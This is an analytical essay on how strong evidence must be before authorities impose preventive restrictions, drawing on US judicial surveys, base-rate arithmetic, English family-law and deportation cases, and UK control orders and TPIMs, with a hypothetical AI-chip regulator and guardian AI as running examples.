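# Standards of proof for restrictions based on predicted violations

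## What does it mean to restrict someone for something they have not done?

A preventive restriction is a limit that an authority places on someone's liberty or activity to stop a future harm rather than to punish a past act. Governments impose such restrictions on suspected terrorists and on firms they suspect of supplying weapons programmes. These restrictions rest on predictions, some of which are wrong, so a legal system that allows them must decide how strong the evidence has to be before an authority can act. Scholars have examined the justification of punishment at length but have paid much less attention to the limits of prevention, according to the summary of Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner's book *Preventive Justice* (2014) on the bookseller Wildy's website.

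Suppose a country has prohibited a certain kind of AI system because it could cause a catastrophe. A company there has ordered several thousand of the specialised chips used to train such systems, leased a building with enough electricity to run them, and begun hiring engineers who used to work on closely related systems. Its managers tell the regulator they want to sell an ordinary, lawful service, but the regulator thinks the company will probably build the prohibited system. So far the company has broken no law, since anyone may buy chips and hire engineers. What may the regulator do, and how sure must it be first?

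### Punishment, preparation and prevention

If the company builds the system and a prosecutor charges it, that is ordinary punishment, and the prosecution has to prove what happened. Criminal law can also punish earlier conduct. In English law a person attempts a crime by doing something "more than merely preparatory" towards it, and people who agree to commit a crime are guilty of conspiracy. Buying chips is plainly preparation, so it would hardly count as an attempt, and a conspiracy charge would need evidence of an agreement. As the UK government explained in its notes to the Terrorism Act 2006, both offences also require a specific crime that someone has attempted or planned, so a general intention is not enough.

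Parliament closed that gap for terrorism. Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything to prepare for acts of terrorism with the intention of committing them or helping someone else to, even without a particular attack in mind. A person who has that intention and owns items that might be useful for terrorism later is guilty. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. In July 2025 Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, announced a plan for a similar offence covering people who prepare mass killings without any particular ideology (BBC, *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*).

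A legislature could write an offence of this kind for prohibited AI. It would still punish something that had already happened, because the prosecution would have to prove both the conduct and the intention beyond reasonable doubt. The regulator in the example may have no such proof, and may not even believe that the company has formed the intention. The managers may mean what they say today, but the regulator may expect them to change their minds within a year, once the chips are running and a competitor has pulled ahead. A preventive restriction can cover that case, but even a broad offence of preparation with intent cannot.

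English courts already restrict people without convicting them of anything. Nathan (2020), in *Punishment the Easy Way*, discusses six men whom a court barred from approaching any girl under 18 in public, after a case about a vulnerable 17-year-old in the care of Birmingham's council. The judge was "sure" the men had invited her into their car for "nefarious purposes". The council reportedly sought an injunction because it doubted a prosecution would succeed, and a civil court needs only to find a fact more likely than not. With orders of this type, a civil court makes a rule for one person, who can then face a criminal penalty for breaking it.

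The two-stage design does not fully separate these orders from punishment. One of the Birmingham men was willing to accept the order but fought it after the judge announced plans to name him publicly. Nathan concludes that such orders are punitive in effect but still defends them.

Preventive restrictions vary widely in severity. The mildest require the company to answer questions, hand over documents or admit inspectors. Stronger ones require notice of large purchases, cap the number of chips, forbid certain hires or freeze a payment. The most severe are seizing the chips, closing the building or detaining the people in charge. Under the UK's Serious Crime Act 2007, a court can already impose much of this range on a company in a single order. The Act's examples include limits on a company's business dealings, the agreements it enters, the premises and items it uses and the staff it employs,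 along with duties to answer an officer's questions at set intervals. But a regulator could not get such an order against the chip company on a prediction alone, because the court must be satisfied that the target has already been involved in serious crime.

### How sure, and of what?

In American law, the government generally needs less proof for milder intrusions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Standards of Proof in Federal Criminal Law* (2026). A police officer who reasonably suspects that someone is armed may pat down that person's outer clothing, but needs stronger evidence, known as probable cause, to make an arrest.

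A standard of proof is how convinced a decision-maker must be that a proposition is true before acting on it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence falls short. A US federal appeals court, in an opinion hosted on FindLaw, called the ordinary civil standard "no more than a tie-breaker." When the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden loses. So when nobody can tell what the chip company will do, it keeps its chips if the regulator bears the burden, but if the company bears it, the company must prove that it will not commit a violation.

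A risk threshold is how probable the future harm must be before the law allows a restriction. Suppose a statute lets the regulator seize chips if there is at least a 20 per cent chance that the company will build the prohibited system, and requires the regulator to show this on the balance of probabilities. The 20 per cent is the risk threshold, and the balance of probabilities, or "more likely than not", is the standard of proof. A legislature can set either one high and the other low. The two are easily confused, and it is harder than it looks to explain what it means to prove a probability.

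Lawyers express standards of proof in words, and two surveys of American judges give a rough idea of what those words mean in practice. *Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) reports on a questionnaire sent to all federal judges, 195 of whom completed it. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) reports how 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, answered similar questions at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. Neither group was a random sample.

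| Standard | What the decision-maker must think | Typical use in the US | Average, federal judges, 1981 | Average, mostly state judges, 2007–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Specific facts give objective grounds for thinking that something may be so | Brief stop or pat-down | 30% | 42% |
| Probable cause | There is a "fair probability" of crime | Arrest, search warrant | 45% | 50% |
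| Balance of probabilities (US: preponderance of the evidence) | It is more likely than not | Most civil cases | 55% | 54% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | It is highly probable | Ending parental rights, some pretrial detention | 75% | 73% |
| Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The decision-maker is firmly convinced | Criminal conviction | 90% | 90% |

British law on preventive orders also uses reasonable belief, which means objective grounds for thinking that something is so. This is a higher standard than reasonable suspicion, which requires only grounds for thinking that something may be so. Neither survey included British judges, but the federal judges in McCauliff's survey put a similar American phrase, "reasonable cause to believe", at 41 per cent on average.

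The judges disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the later survey the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers spread around the average, was 5.4 points for preponderance of the evidence and 22.5 points for reasonable suspicion. A judge one standard deviation below the average would accept about a 20 per cent chance as reasonable suspicion, while one the same distance above it would want about 65 per cent. The judges agreed least about the standards that apply before a trial, and preventive restrictions come early. They also placed probable cause almost level with preponderance, although American courts have held that probable cause does not require a belief to be more likely true than false. Of the 171 federal judges who gave McCauliff a figure for proof beyond reasonable doubt, 21 chose 100 per cent, which no real prosecution could reach.

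Courts mostly refuse to express standards of proof as numbers. The US Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". When a Nevada trial judge told jurors that reasonable doubt was about 7.5 on a ten-point scale, the state's supreme court reversed the conviction, even though the defence had not objected at the time. According to LexPlug's summary of *McCullough v. State*, the court worried that jurors would think a 75 per cent probability of guilt was enough. Several judges wrote to McCauliff that proof is a matter of quality and that they do not think in percentages.

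In 2004, however, the appeals court of the District of Columbia overturned a finding that a juvenile had committed robbery, because the only evidence was a witness who rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. The majority relied on an earlier survey of judges, while the dissenting judge called the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold". Experiments with mock juries give some support to the majority's approach. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* reviews a 1985 study in which Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton found that changing the verbal definition of the standard had no effect on verdicts, but that when jurors were given a figure of 51, 71 or 91 per cent instead, higher figures led to more acquittals.

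Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that, oddly, courts that will not define reasonable doubt readily quote a number from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer. Judges seem more comfortable with a number that compares two kinds of mistake than with one for how convinced a jury should be.

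### Two ways of being wrong

A false positive here means restricting someone who would not have committed the violation, and a false negative means leaving someone unrestricted who goes on to commit it. To use invented figures, suppose that 1,000 companies buy chips on the same scale as the company in the example, and that 20 of them would build the prohibited system if the regulator left them alone. The regulator restricts every company that its prediction method flags, and the method flags 80 per cent of those 20 and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the other 980.

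| | Would build the system if left alone | Would not build it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | 16 (correct) | 98 (false positives) | 114 |
| Left free | 4 (false negatives) | 882 (correct) | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of a population that would commit the violation if left alone, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of those flagged as dangerous who would in fact commit it, here 16 in 114, or about 14 per cent. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of future violators whom the method flags and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, then

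positive predictive value = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

So the regulator stops 16 of the 20 dangerous companies, but six out of every seven companies it restricts would have stayed within the law. This is mainly because the base rate is low. If 200 of the 1,000 companies would build the system, instead of 20, the same method would have a positive predictive value of 67 per cent. When violations are rare, a flag from a method that sounds accurate can fall well short of the balance of probabilities. In this example, it falls short even of the 30 per cent that federal judges attached to reasonable suspicion. How often real predictions of dangerous conduct are wrong has to be measured.

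The 14 per cent figure describes the flagged group, but the regulator may know more about the particular company from an internal plan, a record of a test run or the testimony of a former engineer. This is individualised evidence, meaning evidence about what this actor has done or intends, rather than statistics about similar actors. It can raise or lower the estimate considerably. American law requires specific facts even for reasonable suspicion, and a police officer's hunch does not qualify. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of an officer who stopped two airport travellers because they carried similar bags and seemed to be hiding that they were together. The officer found cocaine, but the Supreme Court still held that there had been insufficient grounds for the stop. A prediction can therefore come true even though nobody was entitled to act on it.

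### Why a guardian AI would need an answer

A guardian AI is a hypothetical, very capable AI to which humans give limited authority to stop people and states from causing catastrophe. It might monitor the world for attempts to build dangerous AI systems and hold powers ranging from inspection to seizure. If it could act only after a violation, it would sometimes act too late, because the completed violation might itself be the catastrophe. If it could act on any suspicion, and few actors were dangerous, most of those it restricted would be harmless, as in the table above. Its designers would therefore have to choose a risk threshold and a standard of proof for each power, and decide who bears the burden of proof.

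They would also have to be more exact than legislatures usually are. A human legal system can leave "reasonable suspicion" vague because many judges apply it. Some would accept a 20 per cent chance and others would want 65, and a higher court can correct some of the worst results. A single guardian AI might apply one reading of the phrase to every chip buyer in the world at once. If that reading were too loose, the AI would restrict every harmless buyer who met it.

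## Can a prediction be proved the way a past act can?

Someone can check the regulator's claim that the chip company bought several thousand chips last year by looking at the invoices, but there is nothing yet to check if the regulator claims that the company will build the prohibited system next year. English judges have worried about this difference for more than fifty years, at first in disputes about compensation.

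In *Mallett v McMonagle*, reported in 1970, Lord Diplock explained that a court deciding what happened in the past treats anything more probable than not as certain. When damages depend on what will happen, or on what would have happened, the court estimates the chance instead and adjusts the award to reflect that chance.

*Davies v Taylor*, reported in 1974, applied the distinction between proving past facts and predicting future events. A woman had left her husband, and five weeks later a negligent driver killed him. He had asked her to come back, she had refused, and he had told his solicitor to start divorce proceedings. She claimed for the support she had lost, which depended on whether she would have returned to him. The trial judge asked whether a reconciliation was more likely than not. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, thought this was the wrong test, but she still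 lost because she had not shown any substantial chance of a reconciliation. Lord Reid said that "you cannot prove that a future event will happen" and that a court can only evaluate the chance. He saw no reason why a claimant with a 60 per cent chance should get everything and one with a 40 per cent chance nothing. *McGregor on Damages* (2009) treats his speech as the leading statement of the distinction.

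The question in that case was what the wife would have done if her husband had lived. Strictly, this was not a prediction, since he was already dead. The regulator faces the same kind of question, because it must judge what the company would do if left alone, and nobody will find out once the regulator has taken the chips.

Not every judge in the case distinguished so firmly between past and future events. Lord Simon described the balance of probabilities as odds of at least 51 to 49 that something "has taken place or will do so", in a passage quoted in a speech published by the UK Supreme Court (2023). A court can coherently ask whether a future event is more likely than not. Lord Reid objected that the answer is a poor basis for dividing up money. But a judge who can award 40 per cent of a sum must either take a child into care or not, so somebody has to decide how large a chance is enough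 to justify a preventive restriction.

### Children "likely" to suffer harm

Under the Children Act 1989, a court in England and Wales may place a child in care only if it is satisfied that the child is suffering, or is "likely" to suffer, significant harm. The House of Lords case *In re H. and Others (Minors)* (1996) concerned a girl of 15 who said her mother's partner had sexually abused her since she was seven or eight. A jury acquitted him. The council still sought care orders for her three younger sisters, relying entirely on her allegation. The judge could not find the allegation proved, but he thought there was a "real possibility" that it was true.

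All five Law Lords agreed that "likely" did not mean more likely than not. Lord Nicholls compared it to asking, before a walk on Kinder Scout, a hill in Derbyshire, whether it is likely to rain. The walker wants to know about any risk worth taking seriously. He defined "likely" in the Act as "a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored", given the nature and gravity of the harm, so the risk threshold falls as the harm gets worse.

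The judges split three to two on what the prediction could rest on. Lord Nicholls, for the majority, held that the council had to prove any disputed fact on the balance of probabilities before the court could infer a risk from it. Otherwise, he argued, a parent would in effect have to disprove any credible accusation, because failing to do so would leave a real possibility that it was true and therefore that the child would be harmed in future. He also pointed out that the Act allows investigations and interim orders on reasonable suspicion or belief, but uses stricter language for a final order.

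Lord Browne-Wilkinson, dissenting, imagined the people responsible for air-raid warnings in 1940 receiving five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft. They could not have found that any one sighting was of an enemy bomber, but they could sensibly have sounded the alarm. He conceded too much in accepting that they could not combine five unproved sightings into a finding that bombers were coming. If each report has a 20 per cent chance of being right and the reports are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If the reports are not independent, for example because all five observers saw the same flock of geese, the chance could stay close to 20 per cent.

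The majority's rule discards information about how probable the past abuse is. Suppose that a man who abused one girl has a 60 per cent chance of harming her sisters, and that a man who did not abuse her has no chance of doing so. If the evidence makes the abuse 45 per cent probable, the sisters' real risk is 27 per cent, but the court must treat it as zero. If the evidence makes the abuse 55 per cent probable, the real risk is 33 per cent, but the court may treat it as 60 per cent. A small change in the evidence can therefore move the risk the court recognises from zero to 60 per cent.

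The Lords knew this when they reconsidered the rule in *Re B* (2008), a similar case where the judge could not decide whether a 16-year-old's allegations against her stepfather were true. Lord Hoffmann said that the law has only two values, 0 and 1. According to the copy of his opinion on the website Stop Injustice Now (2008), he also accepted that there was "no conceptual reason" to reject the air-raid comparison, whose approach might be prudent for some predictions. The House had decided that this approach was wrong for taking children from their parents. Baroness Hale added that the underlying facts had to be proved on the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or its consequences, as Family Law's *Standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities* (2008) reported.

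Lady Hale went further in the UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of J (Children)* (2013). A three-week-old baby had died with multiple fractures, and an earlier judge could not say whether the mother or her then partner was responsible. Years later the mother was living with another man and his children, and the council relied only on the possibility that she was responsible. It weakened its case by choosing not to rely on the earlier judge's finding that she had colluded to hide the truth. The court dismissed the case. Lady Hale wrote that because the threshold for risk was so flexible, it was "all the more important" to base it on proved facts. She also wrote that "prediction is only possible where the past facts are proved". The air-raid example shows that this can't be right as a general claim about prediction, but it makes more sense as a rule about what the state must do before it breaks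 up a family.

### Lord Hoffmann's doubt

Between the two child cases, the Lords had heard the case of Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion in Oldham who was suspected of supporting terrorism. The home secretary wanted to deport him as a danger to national security. A specialist tribunal, the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, first considered each allegation separately: recruiting people for militant training, raising funds, sponsoring trainees and creating a group of radicalised returnees. It found none of them proved to "a high civil balance of probabilities" and allowed his appeal.

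In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords held that this was the wrong method. Lord Hoffmann thought the concept of a standard of proof "not particularly helpful" in such a case, because the question was the extent of a future risk, not whether something had happened. Answering it meant weighing the probability of harm, the importance of the security interest and the serious consequences of deportation. Lord Steyn said it "cannot be right" that the civil standard would prevent a home secretary from deporting someone he was fully entitled to think a real threat.

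Lord Slynn kept more of the ordinary approach. He said that if the government relied on specific past acts, it should in fairness prove them to the civil standard, and the minister could then assess the case as a whole. But the Lords also endorsed the Court of Appeal's view that the evidence taken together might show a man to be dangerous even if no single act could be proved to a high degree of probability. This is close to the air-raid reasoning that the majority had rejected for children. The Court of Appeal had stressed that Rehman was subject to immigration control and so was not in the same position as a British citizen.

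Lord Hoffmann was right that asking whether each allegation is proved does not measure a risk, but that does not rule out applying a standard to the risk itself. A statute could set a risk threshold, and a tribunal could ask whether the evidence meets it. In *Rehman* the Lords required a real possibility of harm but otherwise left the amount of risk to the minister's judgement.

### How much does the split protect?

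Under these cases, a court first finds the past facts to a standard of proof, and someone then judges the risk from those facts. Parliament later gave control orders a similar structure, which required first reasonable suspicion of past involvement in terrorism and then a judgement that the order was necessary.

The first step protects people against accusations that nobody can substantiate, and the family in *Re H* kept their children because of it. But it gives the chip company little protection, because the company admits that it bought the chips, leased the building and hired the engineers, which leaves the regulator with no facts to prove at the hearing. Even when an authority cannot prove a serious allegation, it can often prove several minor facts around it. Lord Nicholls said that the range of relevant facts was infinite, and that facts which were trivial in isolation might together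 show a likelihood of harm.

The outcome then depends on the second step. If the test is a possibility that cannot sensibly be ignored given the gravity of the harm, one chance in a thousand might be enough when the harm is a catastrophe. In the earlier example, 2 per cent of the 1,000 large chip buyers would build the prohibited system. Under that test, the regulator could restrict all 1,000 by proving only that they bought the chips.

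In the family courts, the people and procedures around the second step help keep it in check. A judge makes the prediction, the council bears the burden of proof, and even after finding a risk the judge must ask what would be best for the child. In *Rehman* the minister made the prediction, and the tribunal was expected to defer to any view he could reasonably hold. The tribunal could still overturn a decision that had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister could have reached, and it could decide for itself whether a deportee faced torture. But a minister's decision to restrict people at a 2 per cent risk may pass the first two of these tests.

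### Two numbers

The second step can have its own standard, but then it needs two numbers: a risk threshold and a standard of proof. John Monahan, a psychologist, and David Wexler, a law professor, separated them in *A Definite Maybe* (1978), an article about committing people to psychiatric hospitals. They called the risk threshold the standard of commitment.

One regulator may be 90 per cent sure that the risk of harm exceeds 50 per cent, and another 51 per cent sure that it exceeds 90 per cent. Let *p* be how sure the regulator is and *r* the risk threshold. The overall probability of harm is lowest, at *pr*, if the risk is only just above *r* when the regulator is right and zero when the regulator is wrong. It is highest, at 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), if harm is certain when the regulator is right and the risk is *r* when the regulator is wrong. The range is therefore 45 to 95 per cent for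 the first regulator and about 46 to 95 per cent for the second, so the two rules guarantee nearly the same thing even though the first sounds careful and the second alarmed.

| The regulator is | Lowest overall probability of harm | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure that the risk exceeds 50% | 45% | 95% |
| 51% sure that the risk exceeds 90% | 46% | 95% |
| 90% sure that the risk exceeds 20% | 18% | 92% |
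| 75% sure that the risk exceeds 1% | 0.75% | 75% |

The first two rules guarantee almost the same thing, because swapping *p* and *r* makes no difference to either formula. The third row shows why "beyond reasonable doubt that he is likely to offend" may permit detention at a low probability. American judges put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90 per cent on average. If "likely" means a real possibility, and a court reads that as 20 per cent, the rule permits detention at an overall probability of 18 per cent. The rule may also be easy to satisfy. Suppose 20 per cent of men with a certain criminal record offend again. A prosecutor can prove the record beyond any doubt and, with good enough statistics, can prove the 20 per cent nearly as firmly, so the strict standard of proof adds very little protection.

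American statutes mostly do not specify how likely harm must be. According to *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, California began in 1969 to let hospitals admit mentally disordered people against their will if they were "dangerous to self or others", and most states copied the phrase. Other statutes refer to the "likelihood" of serious harm. Sreenivasan, Weinberger and Garrick note in *Expert Testimony in Sexually Violent Predator Commitments* that the meaning of "likely" is much debated in the laws that allow states to confine sex offenders after their sentences end. In an abstract posted by Blackman (2012) in *From Fredrick Vars*, Fredrick Vars asks whether a 1 per cent chance of a future crime could be clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness. He thinks the case law leaves that possibility open, and argues that the Constitution requires courts to set the standard of proof and the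 definition of "dangerous" together. Using assumptions that favoured the government, he calculated a minimum probability for commitment and found that only one of the 20 jurisdictions with such laws required anything close to it.

Courts can also apply a lower threshold than they say. Janus and Meehl (1997), in *Assessing the Legal Standard for Predictions of Dangerousness in Sex Offender Commitment*, tested the claim that sex offender commitment laws confine only people who are "highly likely" to commit sexual violence. They used published figures on reoffending and on the accuracy of statistical prediction to assess the thresholds courts were actually using. They concluded that moderate claims about the threshold were supportable but extravagant ones were not, and that even the moderate claims required rather optimistic assumptions.

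The formula for positive predictive value can be used to check the threshold a court actually applies. Suppose 25 per cent of the offenders a court considers would reoffend, and the court commits 60 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest. Half of the people it commits would then reoffend. Their average risk cannot be lower than the minimum risk required for commitment, so the court's real threshold is at most 50 per cent, whatever the judges believe. To raise the average to 90 per cent, the court would have to reduce the share of non-reoffenders it commits from 20 per cent to about 2. Janus and Meehl wanted courts to put numbers on their standards and findings so that others could check them. Janus, writing in the *Indiana Law Journal*, thought the US Supreme Court unlikely to set a constitutional minimum for dangerousness.

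### Is one number enough?

There is a good argument that the second layer is an illusion. A probability already expresses uncertainty, so someone unsure of the probability can average the possibilities into a single figure. Suppose one regulator has long records of similar companies. It sees a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 55 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that the risk is 10 per cent, which averages to about 50 per cent. Another regulator has one informant, who says the board has secretly voted to build the system. It gives the informant a 51 per cent chance of telling the truth, and puts the risk at 95 per cent if so and 2 per cent if not, which averages to about 49 per cent. If both must make a final decision today, with the same harms at stake, it is hard to see why they should decide differently.

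Lord Lloyd's dissent in *Re H* was close to this view. He read "satisfied" as a neutral word meaning only that the court had made up its mind, and wanted judges to ask a single question, whether all the evidence showed a real possibility of significant harm. This test is simpler and lets judges weigh all the evidence. It might also reduce mistakes, since judges do confuse the two layers. Law Gazette's *Care orders* describes a case in which a judge wrongly took "likely" to mean probable, years after *Re H* had settled that it did not.

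The usual reply is that a thinly supported estimate should count for less. The estimate already includes part of that discount. If a regulator with one doubtful informant has weighed the informant's reliability honestly, its estimate should already be close to the base rate, and discounting the informant again would be a mistake.

But few regulators have to make a final decision immediately. The second regulator can interview the informant again or demand the board's minutes, and within a week its estimate may be near 95 per cent or near 2. The first regulator has little left to learn. So an estimate based on little evidence supports a short freeze and an urgent inquiry, while a well-supported one is a better basis for a lasting order. The Children Act similarly allows interim measures on reasonable belief but requires proof before a final order.

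When estimates rest on little evidence, their errors also tend to occur together. Suppose a regulator restricts 1,000 companies, each with an estimated 30 per cent risk of a violation. If the estimates come from a well-tested method, about 700 of the companies will be harmless. Now suppose they come from an untested method that is equally likely to be sound or worthless. If it is sound, 60 per cent of the companies are dangerous, and if it is worthless, none are. The expected number of harmless companies is still 700, but the actual number is either 400 or 1,000, and the regulator may never learn which.

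Some legal theorists doubt that proof is a matter of ordinary probability. According to *Common Sense on Standards of Proof*, the civil standard is met when the fact-finder believes a fact more than they disbelieve it, and some of their belief may be committed to neither side. This describes thin evidence well but does not penalise it, since a fact-finder with 30 units of belief, 10 of disbelief and 60 uncommitted would find the fact proved. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* discusses the opposite worry, known as the proof paradox. If 501 of 1,000 spectators at a rodeo got in without paying, any one of them is slightly more likely than not to have done so, yet most people think it would be wrong to hold a spectator liable on that figure alone. The statistics are solid, but there is no evidence about the individual.

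A rule that heavily discounts estimates based on thin evidence would also protect the first company to try building a prohibited system. If nobody has built one before, there are no records of similar companies, so the evidence about any company will be thin.

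## How did the United Kingdom set the threshold for control orders and their successors?

Since 2005, British home secretaries have been able to restrict terrorism suspects whom they can neither prosecute nor deport. Parliament has changed the standard of proof for these restrictions three times, and in 2020 the government tried to restore the original standard.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained foreign suspects without trial. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that this was discriminatory and unlawful. Parliament responded in March 2005 by creating control orders, which also applied to British citizens. Terrorism prevention and investigation measures (TPIMs) replaced control orders in 2011. Under either, the home secretary could make a suspect stay at home overnight, wear an electronic tag, report to the police and avoid certain people and places, and breaking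 any of these rules was a crime.

### A standard for the past only

The 2011 Act sets five conditions for a TPIM. Collins (2012), a High Court judge, quoted them in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v BM*, which he believed was the first full review of a TPIM. In the original wording, the home secretary had to reasonably believe that the person "is, or has been, involved in terrorism-related activity" (condition A), and some of that activity had to be new (condition B). The home secretary also had to reasonably consider restrictions necessary to protect the public from a risk of terrorism (condition C), and the particular measures necessary to prevent or restrict the person's involvement in it (condition D). A court had to give permission, except in urgent cases (condition E).

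Every change to the standard of proof since 2005 has applied to condition A, which concerns past conduct. Parliament has never specified how likely future terrorism must be before restrictions count as necessary.

BM was a British man from East London. Evidence about his activities before 2007 came from an American who had admitted terrorism and hoped that naming others would shorten his sentence. BM's lawyer argued that the government had to show something more recent. Collins held that a reasonable belief in past activity was enough for condition A. Old activity could also satisfy condition B, because the Act counts activity from any time as "new" when someone has never had a TPIM. But without recent activity or an intention to resume, the home secretary would find it harder to establish necessity under condition C. Collins was willing to uphold the order if the material persuaded him that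 BM would be "likely" to return to terrorism-related activity without it. He did not define "likely", a word that had caused much difficulty in the family courts. After reading the secret evidence, he thought the TPIM necessary.

The rule was stricter once a TPIM had reached its time limit. Parliament allowed the home secretary to impose another only on the basis of terrorism-related activity since the previous one began. As Collins pointed out, without such activity the home secretary could not act, even with reason to believe that the person would return to terrorism.

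But condition A covers a lot of conduct. Terrorism-related activity includes encouraging terrorism anywhere in the world, even if the encouragement isn't aimed at a particular attack. Until Parliament narrowed the definition in 2015, it also included helping someone who only encouraged terrorism.

A higher standard of proof for past involvement also does not reliably identify the most dangerous people. Suppose that only people involved in terrorism-related activity might join an attack if left alone. The home secretary is 55 per cent sure that one suspect is involved, and if he is, he has a 10 per cent chance of joining an attack. His overall risk is 5.5 per cent. A second suspect is only 30 per cent likely to be involved but, if he is, has a 50 per cent chance of joining an attack, so his overall risk is 15 per cent. The balance of probabilities would allow restrictions only on the first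 man, even though the second is nearly three times as likely to join an attack. Condition A therefore makes more sense as a way to protect people who have done nothing than as a way to measure danger.

### How the standard rose

| Law or proposal | Standard for past involvement | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control orders, 2005 | Reasonable suspicion | One year, renewable without limit |
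| Control orders that took away liberty, 2005 | Balance of probabilities, applied by a court | Six months, renewable |
| TPIMs, 2011 | Reasonable belief | Two years |
| TPIMs, 2015 | Balance of probabilities | Two years |
| Government bill, 2020 | Reasonable suspicion | One year, renewable without limit |
| TPIMs, 2021 onwards | Reasonable belief | Five years |

The Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 set two standards. For an ordinary control order, the home secretary needed only reasonable grounds for suspecting past or present involvement in terrorism-related activity. An order severe enough to deprive someone of their liberty would have breached the European Convention on Human Rights unless the government first suspended part of its obligations under the Convention. Only a court could make such an order, and it had to be satisfied of the person's involvement on the balance of probabilities.

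No government ever used a derogating control order, but the boundary between the two kinds of order still affected which restrictions ministers imposed. In 2007 the House of Lords held that curfews of 18 hours a day deprived people of their liberty, and home secretaries then kept curfews to 16 hours or less. Parliament had set a stricter standard of proof and a harder procedure for harsher restrictions, which gave ministers a reason to choose milder ones.

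In 2011 a new coalition government wanted a less intrusive system. Parliament raised the standard to reasonable belief, limited each terrorism prevention and investigation measure (TPIM) to two years and removed the power to move suspects to another town. Two men absconded from their TPIMs, in 2012 and 2013, and the government began to worry about people returning from the war in Syria. According to the Home Office's *Post-Legislative Scrutiny of the Terrorism Prevention and Investigation Measures Act 2011* (2016), Parliament responded in 2015 by allowing the home secretary to move a suspect up to 200 miles without consent. The 2015 Act also raised the standard to the balance of probabilities. David Anderson had recommended both the higher standard and a stronger power to control where suspects lived. As Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation at the time, he saw secret material and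 reported on how the government used its powers.

The Home Office considered the 2015 change another rise in the standard. Anderson, by then a member of the House of Lords, later said that reasonable belief and the balance of probabilities meant practically the same thing, since both required the home secretary to think that the person was probably involved. That is a natural reading of "believe", though the federal judges in McCauliff's survey took a similar American phrase to mean a probability below 50 per cent.

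### What the courts checked

In the 2006 case of MB, the Court of Appeal explained how to review a control order. The government suspected that MB, a young British man, meant to travel to Iraq to fight coalition forces. A High Court judge had found the procedure unfair, partly because the reviewing judge did not decide whether the allegations were true on the balance of probabilities.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. The Act required reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the reviewing judge had to decide whether those grounds existed. The judge might face a "matrix of alleged facts", some clear beyond reasonable doubt, some more likely than not and some no more than suspicious circumstances. The question was whether together they justified the suspicion. In 2011 the High Court took the same approach in the case of a man known as CD, whom the government suspected of trying to obtain firearms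 for an attack. It weighed allegations of varying certainty together and upheld the order.

This is closer to *Rehman* than to the rule for taking children into care, under which a court must ignore any unproved allegation. An authority can hardly prove every fact behind a suspicion to a higher standard than the suspicion itself. The higher standard of 2015 did not clearly change this, because it applied to the person's involvement as a whole and not to each piece of intelligence. Several doubtful reports could still together meet the standard, as in the air-raid example.

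*MB* also held that the court must decide for itself whether there were reasonable grounds for suspicion, but should give some deference to the home secretary on whether the order was necessary, because the home secretary was better placed to judge the danger. Judges therefore examined a suspect's alleged past conduct more closely than the prediction about him. He could contest only what the government disclosed, although after the Lords' decision in *AF (No 3)* the government had to disclose enough for him to answer the allegations.

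When a home secretary first asks to impose a TPIM, the court makes only a preliminary check and refuses permission if the decision is "obviously flawed". A full review follows unless the subject gives it up. Jonathan Hall, who became independent reviewer in 2019, is uneasy about how much these reviews can achieve. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026), he reports that courts now question the factual basis of government risk assessments only lightly. He also understands that three people since 2011 could not get public funding for lawyers at their reviews because officials thought their restrictions too mild to justify it. The government rejected his recommendation to impose no new TPIMs until it had fixed the funding problem.

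### The attempt to return to suspicion

Released terrorist prisoners attacked people in London, at Fishmongers' Hall in November 2019 and in Streatham in February 2020. The government then introduced a bill that would have returned the standard to reasonable suspicion and removed the two-year limit.

The UK government's factsheet *Changes to TPIM Standard of Proof and Time Limit* gave three situations in which a lower standard could help. Police might have arrested a suspected radicaliser but lack the evidence to charge him. Someone might move so quickly from watching terrorist material to posing a threat that there was no long history to rely on. Or a person might return from Syria, where evidence of what he had done was hard to collect. The government stressed that only one of the five conditions would become easier to meet, and that the courts had repeatedly accepted the same standard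 for control orders.

Hall, in *Note on Counter-Terrorism and Sentencing Bill*, published in June 2020, saw no need to lower the standard of proof. Five TPIMs were in force in November 2019, and the home secretary had moved three of the people under them away from home, so the higher standard had not prevented even the most severe restrictions. The recent attacks did not support the change either, because a court had already established any convicted terrorist's involvement beyond reasonable doubt. Hall suggested that authorities wanting to save effort could ask for fewer restrictions in each case, which might let them prove less of the person's history, though the courts had not yet tested that approach.

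Hall's evidence has a weakness, because a standard can block a case without any judge refusing it if officials who expect to fail never apply. The five TPIMs in force don't show whether officials had already dropped other suspects for this reason. But Hall had looked closely at how the system operated and had found no sign that anyone wanted a lower standard. Anderson told the Lords that officials had considered several hundred people returning from Syria for these measures, and that the standard had caused no practical problem. According to Anderson, a minister had also told the Commons that the standard had never stopped the government from imposing a TPIM it wanted.

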